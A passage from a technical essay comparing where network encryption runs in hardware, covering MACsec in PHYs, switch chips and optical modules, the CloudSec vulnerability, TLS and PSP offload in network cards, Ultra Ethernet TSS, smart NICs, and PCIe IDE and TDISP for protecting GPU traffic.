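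When several machines share one MACsec group, the assurance is weaker still. They all hold the same key, so a valid tag shows only that some member of the group sent the frame.

An operator can also leave some links unencrypted. In offices, Cisco suggests starting with the cables that users can reach, since the links between switches usually run inside locked wiring closets.

### MACsec PHYs on line cards

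MACsec first became widespread in PHYs. In a large switch or router, the ports sit on removable boards called line cards. Every frame passes through a PHY on the line card, between the switch chip and the cable, so a manufacturer could add encryption by fitting a different PHY without changing the switch chip.

Marvell (2008) announced what it called the first commercially available PHY with MACsec, which had four 1 Gb/s ports. Each port drew less than 500 milliwatts, and encryption added less than 75 milliwatts to that. One of the encryption boxes on NSA's 1984 list drew 85 watts to encrypt 1.544 Mb/s. Per bit, the PHY's encryption took several hundred thousand times less power, though the box's figure also includes its power supply and controls.

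The technology came from D5 Networks, a small company that Marvell had acquired. According to Marvell (2010), it had shipped more than a million ports at 1 and 10 Gb/s by April 2010. Broadcom (2011) followed with a PHY for four 10 Gb/s ports.

Placing encryption at each port also removed a bottleneck. Many routers encrypted IPsec traffic in one central engine that all the ports shared. Cisco gives the example of a router that can forward 200 Gb/s but has an IPsec engine rated at 35 Gb/s. If all the traffic needs encryption, the router can forward only 35 Gb/s. When each port has its own MACsec circuit, encryption capacity grows with the number of ports, and the same router can encrypt all 200 Gb/s. Cisco was promoting MACsec hardware, but its arithmetic is correct.

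These PHYs kept up with Ethernet speeds for more than a decade. AIwire's *Broadcom Delivers Dual 400G MACSec PHY for Hyper-scale Data Center* (2019) describes a Broadcom part that encrypted two 400 Gb/s ports, and Marvell (2020) announced a competing part a few months later. Broadcom made its part pin-compatible with its standard retimers, which clean up fast signals before passing them on, so a manufacturer could design one circuit board and sell it with or without encryption, depending on which chip it soldered on.

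### Into the switch chip

Broadcom (2020) then presented the Jericho2c+, a routing chip that removed the need for a separate MACsec PHY by running MACsec at full rate on every network port. The company said that operators of very large data centres increasingly wanted to encrypt every link leaving their premises, and that the power used by dedicated MACsec parts was becoming harder to accommodate as those links moved to 400 Gb/s.

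*Jericho2c+ Brings 7nm to Routers* (Wheeler, 2020) compares two designs for a line card with 36 ports of 400 Gb/s. The older design needed three Jericho2 chips and 18 MACsec PHYs, while the new one needs only two Jericho2c+ chips. Broadcom put the power saving at 50%.

Moving the encryption, and so dropping the PHYs, explains less than a third of that saving. Wheeler gives the older chip's maximum power as nearly 400 watts and estimates the new one's at about 350. Two new chips would then draw 700 watts and the older set about 1,400, a saving of 700 watts. Three older chips account for up to 1,200 watts of the older set's total, which leaves around 200 watts for the PHYs, or 11 watts each. Most of the rest of the saving comes from a newer manufacturing process and from needing two routing chips instead of three. These estimates rely on a vendor's percentage, but the rough proportions should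 hold.

The change still mattered to buyers, because removing 18 chips also makes the board smaller, simpler and cheaper. Other companies made the same move. WWT lists Cisco's Silicon One, Juniper's Trio and Nokia's FPx as chips with MACsec built in, replacing the add-on chips in earlier routers. Arista says its line cards with MACsec on every 100 and 400 Gb/s port remove "the need for additional encryption devices".

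Broadcom's Jericho4 is the clearest recent example. Broadcom (2025) says the chip encrypts with MACsec on every port at full speed. The company designed it to join AI clusters in different buildings or cities over more than 100 km, and it can combine four 800 Gb/s links into one logical port of 3.2 Tb/s. In the same announcement, Broadcom also promotes two other switch chips, Tomahawk 6 and Tomahawk Ultra, but claims MACsec only for Jericho4.

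Other chip designers can license a ready-made MACsec circuit. insideHPC's *Terabit Ethernet* (2025) reports that Rambus offers one for ports of 1.6 and 3.2 Tb/s, so a lack of fast enough designs is unlikely to push MACsec back out of the chip as ports get faster.

### Into the optical module

The most recent MACsec products encrypt data in the pluggable optical module, at the edge of the switch. Long-distance modules contain a coherent digital signal processor (DSP), a chip that encodes outgoing data in the strength and phase of light and decodes incoming data. Since all the data already passes through this chip, its designer can add MACsec to it.

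Marvell (2026) announced two such processors in March 2026, Electra for 1.6 Tb/s and Libra for 800 Gb/s. Modules based on them can connect data centres up to 1,000 km apart at those speeds. Marvell expected to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026. Converge Digest reports that Marvell has also added MACsec to Aquila M, a processor for the simpler "coherent-lite" links.

Marvell's *MACsec is moving to the module in scale-across networks* argues for putting MACsec in the optical module rather than in the switch chip or a separate chip on the board. Space on a switch chip is scarce, so building MACsec in raises the chip's cost. A separate chip takes up room on the board and would probably need a retimer beside it. Upgrading MACsec in either of these designs may require taking the switch offline. Adding MACsec to the module requires no additional parts and doesn't change the module's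 size, and an operator can replace a module at any time.

Marvell sells these modules, and some of its arguments for them are stronger than others. The retimer argument is the weakest, because Broadcom's 2019 MACsec PHY was itself a retimer, so a board that already needed one gained encryption without an additional chip. Marvell also says that modules can cut the cost of long-distance networking by up to 75%, but that figure compares modules with older optical transmission systems and is unrelated to where the encryption happens.

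The argument about replacement is much stronger, because a module slides out of a socket on the front of the switch, while a switch chip is soldered to a board. An operator who wants encryption on six long-distance links can buy twelve modules and leave the rest of the network alone. The module resembles the standalone encryptor, which a company could also add to one line at a time and replace when it failed or became outdated.

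But the module is less independent than a standalone box. It takes its power from the switch, and Marvell is working with other companies to make their switches and routers compatible with module-based MACsec. A true bump-in-the-wire device wouldn't need that compatibility work.

| | Separate PHY on the line card | Inside the switch chip | Inside the optical module |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power** | About 11 W for two 400 Gb/s ports, by the estimate above | No additional chip, but a larger switch chip | No additional chip, but a larger signal processor |
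| **Cost** | More chips and board space on each line card that has it | Chip area that every buyer pays for, used or not | A dearer module, only on the links that need it |
| **To replace it** | Swap the line card | Swap the line card or the whole switch | Swap the module |
| **Plaintext travels** | Across the board to the PHY | Only inside the switch chip | Across the board and through the module's socket |

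Latency gives little reason to prefer one of the three placements over another. WWT calls MACsec's effect on it negligible, and Marvell's and Broadcom's announcements give no figures for comparing the placements. Some delay is unavoidable, because MACsec's 32 extra bytes take 2.6 nanoseconds to send at 100 Gb/s. A receiver that holds a 1,518-byte frame until it has checked the tag also waits about 120 nanoseconds for the whole frame to arrive. Light travels about 25 metres through fibre in that time, so the delay would be unnoticeable on a link between cities.

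### The CloudSec flaw

MACsec encryption ends at the first router, so it can't by itself protect traffic that crosses somebody else's routed network. For companies with several data centres, Cisco offered CloudSec, which encrypted traffic in a switch at one site and decrypted it in a switch at another. CloudSec was part of Application Centric Infrastructure (ACI), Cisco's system for managing a data centre's switches together. Like MACsec, it ran in the switch hardware at the speed of the port. The line card Cisco introduced in July 2020 supported both MACsec and CloudSec on all 16 of its 400 Gb/s ports.

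On 5 July 2023 Cisco disclosed a serious flaw in it, CVE-2023-20185, caused by the way the switches implemented the cipher. An attacker positioned between two sites, with no password or other access, could collect the encrypted traffic, break the encryption, and read or change the data. Recorded Future's *CVE-2023-20185* (2023) lists a severity score of 7.4 out of 10 and classifies the flaw under two standard weaknesses, inadequate encryption strength and insufficiently random values. The second would fit a fault in how the switches generated keys or nonces, but the public records don't give the exact cause.

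The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Cisco Nexus 9000 Series Fabric Switches* (2023) lists the affected equipment as the Nexus 9332C and 9364C switches, and Nexus 9500 switches with one particular line card. It notes that there was no patch or workaround. Cisco advised customers to turn the encryption feature off, according to Dark Reading's *Patchless Cisco Flaw Breaks Cloud Encryption for ACI Traffic* (2023).

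Cisco "has not released and will not release" software updates to fix the vulnerability, according to GCVE's *GSD-2023-20185*. According to CraftedSignal's *Cisco ACI Multi-Site CloudSec Encryption Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2024), a security alert feed and a weaker source, Cisco has since deprecated and removed the feature.

Cisco did not explain its refusal. Most likely, the fault was in the chips and a software update could not fix it, although Cisco may also have decided that too few customers used CloudSec to justify the work. Because the encryption was built into the switch, customers could not replace it separately when it failed. They had to send traffic between their sites unencrypted or encrypt it another way, such as with MACsec on a private line or a pair of separate encryption boxes.

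## IPsec, TLS and PSP in network cards

Encrypting in the servers' network cards protects data inside each switch, where MACsec leaves it unencrypted, and takes work off the processors. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022) report in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* that software encryption used about 0.7% of Google's processing power. That figure covers only remote procedure calls (RPCs), the requests and replies that programs on different servers exchange.

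Besides MACsec, the cards described here encrypt with IPsec, TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol that secures web pages), or PSP, which Google designed for network cards.

### Lookaside and inline encryption

A server can offload encryption to hardware in two ways. With a lookaside accelerator, the processor puts plaintext in memory and submits a request. The accelerator reads the plaintext, encrypts it and writes the ciphertext back to memory, where the network card reads it. With inline offload, the network card encrypts the data while sending it, so the data leaves memory only once and the processor has no second device to manage.

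*Autonomous NIC Offloads* (Pismenny, Eran and colleagues, 2021) measured the overhead of sending data to a separate accelerator and back by comparing Intel's QuickAssist, a lookaside accelerator, with the AES instructions built into an Intel processor. Each test used a single processor core and 16 KB blocks of data.

| Cipher | QuickAssist, 1 thread | QuickAssist, 128 threads | AES instructions, 1 thread |
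|---|---|---|---|
| AES-CBC with SHA-1 (older) | 249 MB/s | 3,144 MB/s | 695 MB/s |
| AES-GCM | 249 MB/s | 3,109 MB/s | 3,150 MB/s |

A single thread spends most of its time waiting for QuickAssist, but 128 threads can overlap their waits. With the older cipher, QuickAssist with 128 threads was 4.5 times as fast as the processor, whose AES instructions did not speed up the SHA-1 half of the work. With AES-GCM, QuickAssist with 128 threads only matched one thread using the processor's own instructions, and an ordinary application might need substantial rewriting to run that many threads. Most of the team worked for NVIDIA, which sells inline cards, but they used the standard speed test of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, which anyone with the hardware can repeat.

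The AES instructions still take up processor time. With 16 KB blocks, cryptography accounted for up to 74% of the cycles the processor spent sending TLS traffic and up to 60% of those spent receiving it. Inline offload is meant to free those cycles.

### Why TLS was harder to move than IPsec

Each IPsec packet carries the key identifier, sequence number and authentication tag that a card needs to decrypt it, so the card can process packets in any order.

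TLS normally runs on top of TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes in order and resends any that are lost. TLS cuts an application's data into records of up to 16 KiB, each with one tag at the end. TCP then cuts the stream into packets without regard to where the records begin, so a packet can contain the end of one record and the start of the next. A full record takes up about twelve packets of 1,500 bytes.

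A card that receives a packet from the middle of a TLS record can't decrypt it from the packet alone. It needs the number of earlier records, because TLS 1.3 builds the nonce from that count, as well as the packet's position within the record and the tag calculation for the record's earlier bytes. The card can carry this state from one packet to the next when they arrive in order, but it loses the state when a packet goes missing. Holding the later packets until the missing one arrives would take more memory than a card can spare.

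Chelsio's T6 card, released in 2016, got around this by taking over the whole TCP connection. The card tracked the sequence, requested missing data and put packets back in order, so its encryption circuits always received data in order. As a result, the server's TCP software no longer controlled the connection. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) notes that the T6 removes the TCP options that the server's software adds, which rules out many extensions to TCP.

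Operating system developers disliked the approach more broadly because networking code changes too quickly for chips to keep up. Pismenny and colleagues counted changes to Linux's networking code over about a decade and found that developers modified between 5% and 25% of the lines in each component every year. Fixing a security hole in TCP code is also much quicker with a software patch than with a new card. Linux's developers refused to support TCP on the card, and Microsoft deprecated its support. Netflix, which tunes TCP for video, told the researchers it didn't want the protocol "sealed up in an ASIC".

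### How a ConnectX card encrypts TLS without running TCP

NVIDIA's ConnectX-6 Dx (2020) and ConnectX-7 (2023) leave TCP in software and take over only the cryptography. Pismenny and colleagues, who designed the method, call it autonomous offload.

1. The two ends agree on keys in software, as in any TLS connection. The Linux kernel then gives the card the key and the position in the TCP stream where the first record starts.
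2. The kernel builds each record in plaintext, with dummy bytes where the tag should go.
3. The kernel's TCP code cuts the record into packets and hands them to the card as if they were already encrypted.
4. The card replaces the plaintext with ciphertext, fills in the real tag, and notes where the next packet should start.

GCM doesn't change the length of the data, so the card never adds or removes a byte, and TCP's count of the bytes it has sent stays correct. If a cipher mode lengthened the data, the card would send bytes that TCP hadn't counted and couldn't resend.

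If a packet is lost, TCP hands its plaintext to the card to be encrypted again. The card's driver tracks the position the card expects next, so it notices that the packet is out of order. It queues an instruction before the packet to set the card back to the right record. The card may also have to reread the earlier part of that record from memory to rebuild the tag calculation. According to Gao and colleagues, without the instruction the card encrypts with the wrong record number and the receiver gets garbage.

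Receiving is harder because the card can't control which packets arrive or in what order. As long as packets arrive in order, the card decrypts them, checks the authentication tags and marks each packet as done. The kernel then skips decryption for any record whose packets are all marked. Suppose one record starts in packet 1, the next in packet 5, and another in packet 9.

If packet 2 goes missing, the card can't process packets 3 and 4 and passes them up still encrypted. It read the first record's length in packet 1, so it can calculate that the next record starts in packet 5. It reads the header there and starts decrypting again with packet 6. When the resent packet 2 arrives, the card passes it up without processing it, and the kernel decrypts the first record in software.

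Losing packet 5 is worse, because it contained the header that gives the length of the second record. Without that length, the card can't locate any later record, so it searches the arriving bytes for a likely header, with one of six valid type codes, the right version number and a plausible length. Random bytes would pass this test at about one position in 11 million, so the card sends each match to the kernel for confirmation. Meanwhile, it uses the length in each header to find where the next should be, and checks that a header appears there. The kernel replies once TCP has put the stream back in order, and includes the number of records so far, which the card needs for the nonce. The card then resumes at the next record.

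Records that the card has only partly decrypted take the kernel more work than records the card hasn't decrypted at all. GCM computes its tag over ciphertext, so the kernel must re-encrypt the decrypted parts to check the tag. The data always gets through, though, because the card is an optional accelerator and the kernel can do all of the work whenever the card falls out of sync with the stream.

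### How much the offload saves

Pismenny and colleagues connected two servers directly with 100 Gb/s ConnectX-6 Dx cards. One processor core sent TLS traffic 3.3 times as fast with the offload as without it, and received it 2.2 times as fast. They then deliberately dropped or reordered packets. The table gives throughput with the offload as a multiple of software TLS throughput under the same conditions.

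| Packets lost or reordered | Sender, with loss | Receiver, with loss | Receiver, with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.86 |
| 1% | 1.76 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| 2% | 1.60 | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| 5% | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.00 |

The offload never did worse than software, but reordering on the receiving side removed most of the gain. With 2% of packets out of order, the card fully decrypted only 24% of records. Loss and reordering on the internet are each typically 2% or less, and a well-run data centre can avoid most loss, so the upper rows are more realistic for a data centre.

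They also tested a web server running on one core. With the offload, it sent encrypted pages 2.7 times as fast for 256 KiB files, 11% faster for 4 KiB files, and 0–10% faster for files of 1 KiB or less. The best results used a version that skips copying. Normally the kernel encrypts a copy of the file to avoid overwriting the original, but when the card encrypts, the kernel can send it the original directly. The file must then not change while it is in transit, because if a packet were lost and the file changed before TCP resent it, the card would use the same nonce for different data.

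Gao and colleagues, who had no stake in the card, tested it while building SMT, an encrypted protocol for data centres that uses the TLS circuits of existing cards. To check whether those circuits worked with protocols other than TCP, they changed the protocol number in outgoing packets just before the card received them, and the card still encrypted the packets correctly. They then ran SMT between two servers with ConnectX-7 cards at 100 Gb/s, with the cards' encryption on and off.

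The card made much less difference here. It raised throughput by 5–11% for 1 KB messages and 4–9% for 8 KB messages. At a fixed load of 1.2 million requests a second, it cut processor use by 4% on the server and 1.5% on the client. It shortened the round trip of a single request by at most 7%, and a test with remote storage showed no clear benefit. The researchers left decryption on the card switched off, partly because their protocol didn't support it and partly because they consider it often impractical. Decryption on the card conflicts with protocols that wrap packets inside other packets, and the card can delay delivery while it waits for a whole record.

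The two sets of results are compatible because the card removes only the processor time spent on encryption, which grows with the number of bytes. The rest of the network software takes time for every packet or message, so the gain is large only for large transfers. Gao and colleagues cite a report that half of the RPCs it covered had median requests under 1,530 bytes and median replies under 315 bytes, and another that 90% of RPCs in production are smaller than 10 KB. A company that streams video gets close to the large factors, while one whose servers mostly exchange short messages probably saves a few per cent.

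Buyers seem to have paid nothing extra for it. Pismenny and colleagues found that the list prices of ConnectX cards in March 2020 depended on speed and number of ports. Newer generations cost about the same as older ones, although each added functions.

### PSP: deriving the key from the packet

Google looked at both TLS and IPsec before it invented PSP. Its servers run programs for many customers at once, so it wanted a separate key for every connection. According to Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, a card would have to support millions of live connections and 100,000 new ones a second at peak.

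They rejected TLS because the card and the kernel have to keep too much shared state synchronized, and because it covers only TCP. IPsec offload didn't scale, because existing engines were designed for a small number of tunnels between sites and keep the full state of every encrypted connection in a table on the card. At 256 bytes per entry and two entries per connection, ten million connections need about 5 GB. The ConnectX-6 Dx in the 2021 tests had 4 MiB of memory, enough for about 20,000 TLS connections.

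The memory argument is weaker than it looks, since a card can keep the overflow in the server's memory and fetch it when needed. Pismenny and colleagues tried this with 128,000 connections, and the offload still beat software TLS by 53%. But they were sending large files, so one fetch served a whole batch of packets. Google's traffic includes many short messages, and its rate of new connections would also require constant changes to the table.

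PSP (the name stands for PSP Security Protocol) removes most of the table. Suppose server A wants to send to server B.

1. B's card holds a secret device key that it generated itself. B's software asks the card for a receive key. The card picks an identifier, combines it with the device key in a one-way function, and returns the identifier and the resulting key.
2. B sends both to A over a channel that is already secure, such as a TLS connection.
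3. A's software attaches the key to each packet that it gives to its own card. A's card encrypts the packet, puts the identifier in a readable header, and doesn't need to remember the key.
4. B's card reads the identifier, computes the same key again from its device key, and decrypts.

B's card therefore needs the same small amount of memory for ten connections as for ten million. A's software still has to store its sending keys, but ordinary server memory is good enough for that, because a slow key fetch only makes the packet leave slightly later. A receiver that stalls may have to drop arriving packets.

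Anyone who learned a card's device key could derive the key of every connection into that card and read all the traffic they carry. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, the device key must be impossible to read out of the hardware, and the card should replace it regularly, usually once a day. The card also stores the previous key so that existing connections keep working, and a bit in each packet's header shows which of the two applies. Applications have to reconnect before the next replacement. Some cards let a server's software request the connection key for any identifier. On those cards, the driver should discard both device keys when it starts, in case an earlier operating system on the same machine had collected connection keys.

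PSP also lets the sender leave part of each packet readable by setting an offset where encryption starts. Google uses this to leave part of the TCP header in plaintext, still protected from changes by the tag, so that its network engineers can sample packets and work out which application sent them. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh call this a critical feature and say IPsec can't provide it.

By 2022 the offload was saving 0.5% of Google's processing power, about 70% of what encryption had used. Throughput for 1 MB messages tripled when Google combined PSP with software that avoids copying data. Both ends of a connection have to support PSP, so Google wrote a software version to let machines with new cards communicate with machines with old ones. The Linux kernel has no software version and supports PSP only for TCP and only on capable cards. There is also no standard way for two machines to agree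 on the keys.

IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft for a successor to IPsec's packet format, proposes deriving keys in a way "similar in spirit to the PSP architecture". The proposal is meant for cloud services with very large numbers of users and for large computing clusters.

### Ultra Ethernet

Servers in AI clusters mostly use remote direct memory access (RDMA) instead of TCP. With RDMA, a network card writes data straight into another machine's memory without involving software on either side. TLS offload does not help with RDMA traffic, because it relies on the kernel to build the TLS records and RDMA bypasses the kernel.

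The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, a group of networking and computing companies formed in 2023, released a protocol for such clusters in June 2025. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* describes it as a form of RDMA that will coexist for some time with the older, widely used form. The protocol includes an optional, self-contained encryption layer, the Transport Security Sub-layer (TSS).

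*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains how TSS works. The operator groups network cards into secure domains, for example one per customer. All members of a domain share a secret key, and a management service updates the key and the membership. TSS encrypts packets with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key and a 16-byte tag.

Sharing a key among thousands of cards raises the nonce problem again, because two senders might use the same nonce. In one mode of TSS, each card derives its own key from the domain key and an address, such as its own. The receiver can derive the same key from the address on the packet, so cards don't have to store a key for every pair of machines. TSS also XORs a mask into each nonce to defend against attacks that exploit many packets with identical nonces and contents.

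Every member could still derive the others' keys from the domain key, so a valid tag shows only that some member of the domain sent the packet, as in a shared MACsec group. The scheme separates customers well, but it gives little protection within a domain if an intruder takes over one member's card.

TSS protects traffic between network cards, but not on the bus between a card and its server's memory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* reports that the designers meant it for hardware in smart network cards. Chip designers can already license a TSS circuit, Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)*, which runs at up to 1.6 Tb/s.

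### Cards at 800 Gb/s

At 800 Gb/s, a full-size 1,500-byte packet passes in about 15 nanoseconds. General-purpose processor cores on the card can't keep up, so encryption at such speeds has to run in dedicated circuits. *SCENIC* (Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues, 2026) calculates a budget of 167 nanoseconds per packet for a card at only 200 Gb/s with packets of about 4 KB, and considers even that too short for embedded cores to run congestion control on every packet.

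Such cards are on the market in 2026. *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026) presents Broadcom's model, which encrypts with PSP as packets pass through. The board draws 50 to 55 watts, not counting the optical modules. In Broadcom's tests it reached 791 Gb/s with 16 TCP connections and 781 Gb/s with RDMA, both close to the limit of the link. Shah doesn't give separate results with encryption on, so the tests don't show how PSP affects performance at this speed. Broadcom expects future cards to need 1.6 to 3.2 Tb/s.

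The Thor Ultra also has features that protect the card from the server it sits in. The card uses a secret fixed in its chip's fuses to check that its firmware is genuine before running it. It can also prove its identity to another party with SPDM, a standard device authentication protocol.

### Cards that take orders from someone other than the server

A server's operating system controls an ordinary network card, but newer cards can run independently of it. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, 2024) describes cards with their own processor cores and their own operating system, such as Ubuntu Linux. Manufacturers call them smart network cards or data processing units (DPUs). Whoever administers such a card can set traffic rules that the server's software can't change.

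In the mid-2010s Microsoft's Catapult project began fitting the company's data centre servers with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA sat between the server's network card and the switch at the top of the rack, so every packet in either direction went through it. This made it a bump-in-the-wire in the sense of the IPsec architecture document, though it was inside the server's case. Encryption was one of its jobs. Once software had set up the key for a flow, the FPGA encrypted and decrypted at the full speed of the link, and the server's programs handled only plaintext. Microsoft's engineers estimated that AES-GCM at 40 Gb/s would otherwise occupy about five processor cores.

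Microsoft kept a device in that position in the line but gradually merged it with the network card. Azure used the FPGA for AccelNet, which applies the rules of each customer's virtual network to passing packets. Ramhorst and colleagues list AccelNet, Amazon's Nitro and Alibaba's equivalent among the large-scale deployments of smart network cards. A later version put the FPGA and the network chip on one board. Microsoft then bought Fungible, a DPU maker, in 2023 and announced its own DPU in 2024.

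Catapult's FPGA could process packet contents because the network card sent it plaintext. If the card had done TLS encryption itself, as a ConnectX-6 Dx can, the FPGA would have received ciphertext.

Amazon's Nitro cards go furthest in using the card as a security boundary. They handle networking and storage for Amazon's cloud servers, and they encrypt stored data and the traffic between many types of server. Because the cards do this work, Amazon can rent out a whole server without running any of its own software on the main processor. The customer then controls everything that runs on the processor, including the operating system, but still can't reach other customers' traffic, because the card controls what gets through and accepts commands only from Amazon. *SADRA* (Rasifard, Farahani Khojasteh and colleagues, 2026) cites Nitro and NVIDIA's BlueField as deployed systems that put security-critical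 functions beyond the control of host software.

Their own prototype applies the idea to individual requests in clusters where programs use memory on other machines. Two cards check every request in hardware. The one at the sending end checks that the program has permission, and the one beside the memory checks that nobody has revoked it. The prototype sustained 89.5 Gb/s, compared with 90 to 91 Gb/s without any checks, and slowed a recommendation model by no more than 1.8%.

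The security proof assumes that an attacker controls all the software on the server, including the hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines. It excludes physical attacks and treats the card's firmware, and anything that can modify it, as trustworthy. These assumptions suit a cloud company that keeps its servers in its own buildings, but they would suit an outside inspector much less well, because the operator of the servers has physical access to the cards. This bears directly on proposals to govern AI accelerators through their network cards.

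### A card that encrypts also reads

An inline card has to receive plaintext to encrypt it, so it can also process the data in other ways. Pismenny and colleagues explain how the same design could search the contents of passing messages for known patterns, which inspection software now does on the main processor.

That is usually acceptable for a company that owns both the server and the card, but it conflicts with trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas of a processor whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's operator. Customers use TEEs to run sensitive work on someone else's servers. If a program inside a TEE passes plaintext to a network card, the protection ends at the card, which may belong to the operator the customer wants to keep out.

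Gao and colleagues conclude that IPsec and PSP are incompatible with this kind of computing, and that TLS fits because the program can run it entirely inside the TEE. Their design trusts the network card by default. If the card isn't trustworthy, they require users to turn off the offload so that the card handles only encrypted packets. The processor then does all the encryption, which eliminates the savings measured above.

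Another option is to make the card itself a trusted component. Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025), in *TNIC*, designed such a card and built four distributed systems on it. They measured up to six times the performance of systems that rely on TEEs in the main processor. The customer then has to trust the maker and firmware of the card as well as those of the processor. The plaintext also still has to travel from the processor to the card over a PCIe bus, which needs its own encryption.

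## PCIe IDE and encryption on accelerator links

Until a few years ago, everything on the PCIe bus between a server's processor and its accelerators travelled in plaintext. This became a problem once cloud companies began renting out trusted execution environments. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the early ones protected work inside the processor and encrypted its data in system memory. But large language models run mostly on GPUs, so a server with a well-protected processor still sent prompts and model weights over the bus unencrypted.

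### The attack on the bus

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the simplest attack, which uses a PCIe bus analyzer, an instrument engineers use to debug new chips. It plugs in between the host and the device, records everything that crosses the copper lines, and turns it into a readable log. A data centre technician could use one to copy a customer's data, or a model's weights while the server loads them into the GPU. An interposer, a more elaborate device in the same place, could also change a command on its way to the GPU.

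The operator's software is a threat too. The hypervisor decides which device a virtual machine gets, so a dishonest operator could give the customer a fake GPU that leaks whatever it receives. Encrypting the link would not prevent this.

Model weights are the main target, since anyone who copies them has the whole model. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* cites a 2024 RAND report in which experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which runs workloads inside trusted execution environments, would help protect weights. RAND also noted that GPUs at the time lacked protection against physical attacks. NVIDIA says it aims to protect against "basic physical attacks", such as an interposer on the bus, but treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

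### Device identity and key exchange

PCI-SIG, the industry body that maintains PCIe, answered with Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), an optional feature of the ports at each end of the bus. Before two ports can encrypt, the host has to use SPDM, a device authentication protocol, to establish what it is connected to. Broadcom's Thor Ultra card also uses SPDM. Intel once hosted a separate PCIe specification for device security, but has deprecated it and now directs designers to SPDM.

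SPDM messages need a way to reach a device before any encrypted channel exists. As ahmedalsawi (2023) explains, PCIe provides a pair of mailbox registers in the device's configuration space, and the host and device exchange messages through them. CXL Consortium (2021) slides and Cadence, a maker of chip design tools, describe roughly the same sequence. (CXL is a related bus standard that runs over PCIe's wiring and has its own version of IDE.)

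1. The device presents a certificate for a private key that is unique to it. NVIDIA fuses this key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, according to NVIDIA.
2. The host sends a random number. The device returns measurements, which are fingerprints of its firmware and settings, along with that number, and signs them together. The random number stops an attacker from passing off an old answer as a new one.
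3. Host and device run a key exchange tied to the identity just established, and get a secure session.
4. The host sends the IDE keys to the device inside that session.
5. The host configures the ports at both ends and switches the encryption on.

The two ends can keep the session open and use it to send fresh IDE keys later. IDE packets carry a bit that shows which of two key sets is in use, so the ports can change keys without stopping traffic, much as MACsec ports do.

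### How IDE protects a packet

A PCIe packet has a header and often data. There are three kinds of packet: posted requests, typically memory writes, which get no reply; non-posted requests, typically reads, which require one; and completions, which are the replies.

PCIe lets writes overtake reads and completions, because otherwise two devices could each block the other while waiting for a reply. A single packet counter for the whole link would therefore fail, since packets can legitimately arrive out of order. IDE instead splits each encrypted stream into three sub-streams, one for each kind of packet, and packets must stay in order within a sub-stream. Each sub-stream has its own key and counter in each direction, so a stream uses six keys.

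To send a write, the port does the following.

1. It adds a short prefix that identifies the stream, the sub-stream and the key set.
2. It encrypts the data with AES-GCM and a 256-bit key, and builds the nonce from the sub-stream's counter.
3. It computes a 96-bit authentication tag over the header and the data, and attaches it.

IDE leaves the packet header unencrypted, although the tag protects it from changes. Anyone with an analyzer on the link can read each packet's type, length, target address and sending device. Switches need some of this information to route packets. An optional mode encrypts part of the address.

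A 12-byte tag and a 4-byte prefix add about 6% to a 256-byte write. IDE can also use one tag for up to eight packets, which cuts the overhead to about 2%, but the receiver then can't check any of them until the last one arrives.

The sender doesn't transmit the counter. The receiver keeps its own and uses it to decrypt each packet and check its tag. If an attacker records a packet and sends it again, the check fails because the receiver's counter has already advanced. If an attacker deletes a packet, the check fails on the next one because the two counters no longer match. PCIe's ordinary error detection sits below IDE and resends packets damaged by noise, so a failed tag check usually indicates tampering or a serious fault. After a failure, the stream changes from a "secure" to an "insecure" state, according to SemiWiki, a site about chip design.

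Counters inside each sub-stream can't detect every harmful change of order. Suppose a GPU writes its results to the server's memory and then answers a read request with "finished". If an attacker holds back the write and lets the answer through, the processor reads old data from memory and treats it as the result. To catch this, the sender includes in each read request and completion the number of writes it has sent since the last one. The receiver compares that with the number of writes it has received, and reports an error if any are missing.

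### Link IDE and selective IDE

Many GPU servers have a PCIe switch between the processor and the GPUs, and IDE has two modes that treat it differently.

Link IDE protects all traffic between two ports that connect directly. As with MACsec, any switch on the path handles plaintext.

Selective IDE runs between two ports that may have switches between them, such as the processor's port and the GPU's. Each switch reads the header, picks the output port and forwards the rest as ciphertext. The mode is called selective because it covers only the traffic that the host assigns to the stream. Every switch on the path has to support forwarding IDE packets without decrypting them, and NVIDIA lists this as a condition for using IDE with its GPUs behind a switch.

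Selective IDE is the useful mode for a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator controls the switch and its firmware. It amounts to end-to-end encryption on the bus, but it stops at the GPU's port, so it doesn't protect data the GPU sends over its other links.

### How TDISP locks a device

IDE protects packets in transit, but the hypervisor still configures the devices. The hypervisor could wait until a customer's virtual machine had checked a GPU, then reassign the GPU's memory addresses so that data went to the wrong place. For that reason, devices normally can't directly access a protected virtual machine's private memory.

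The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) makes that refusal unnecessary. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes it as an optional addition to the PCIe specification, almost two years in development. TDISP combines IDE with an older PCIe feature that lets one physical card appear as several devices, so a protected virtual machine can take over a whole card or one share of it.

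*PCI/IDE* (Williams, 2024), a set of Linux patches, describes two trusted security managers that handle link encryption. One is on the platform, within the processor's trusted hardware and firmware and outside the hypervisor's control. The other runs on the device.

1. The hypervisor assigns the device to the virtual machine and configures it as usual. The device is in its unlocked state.
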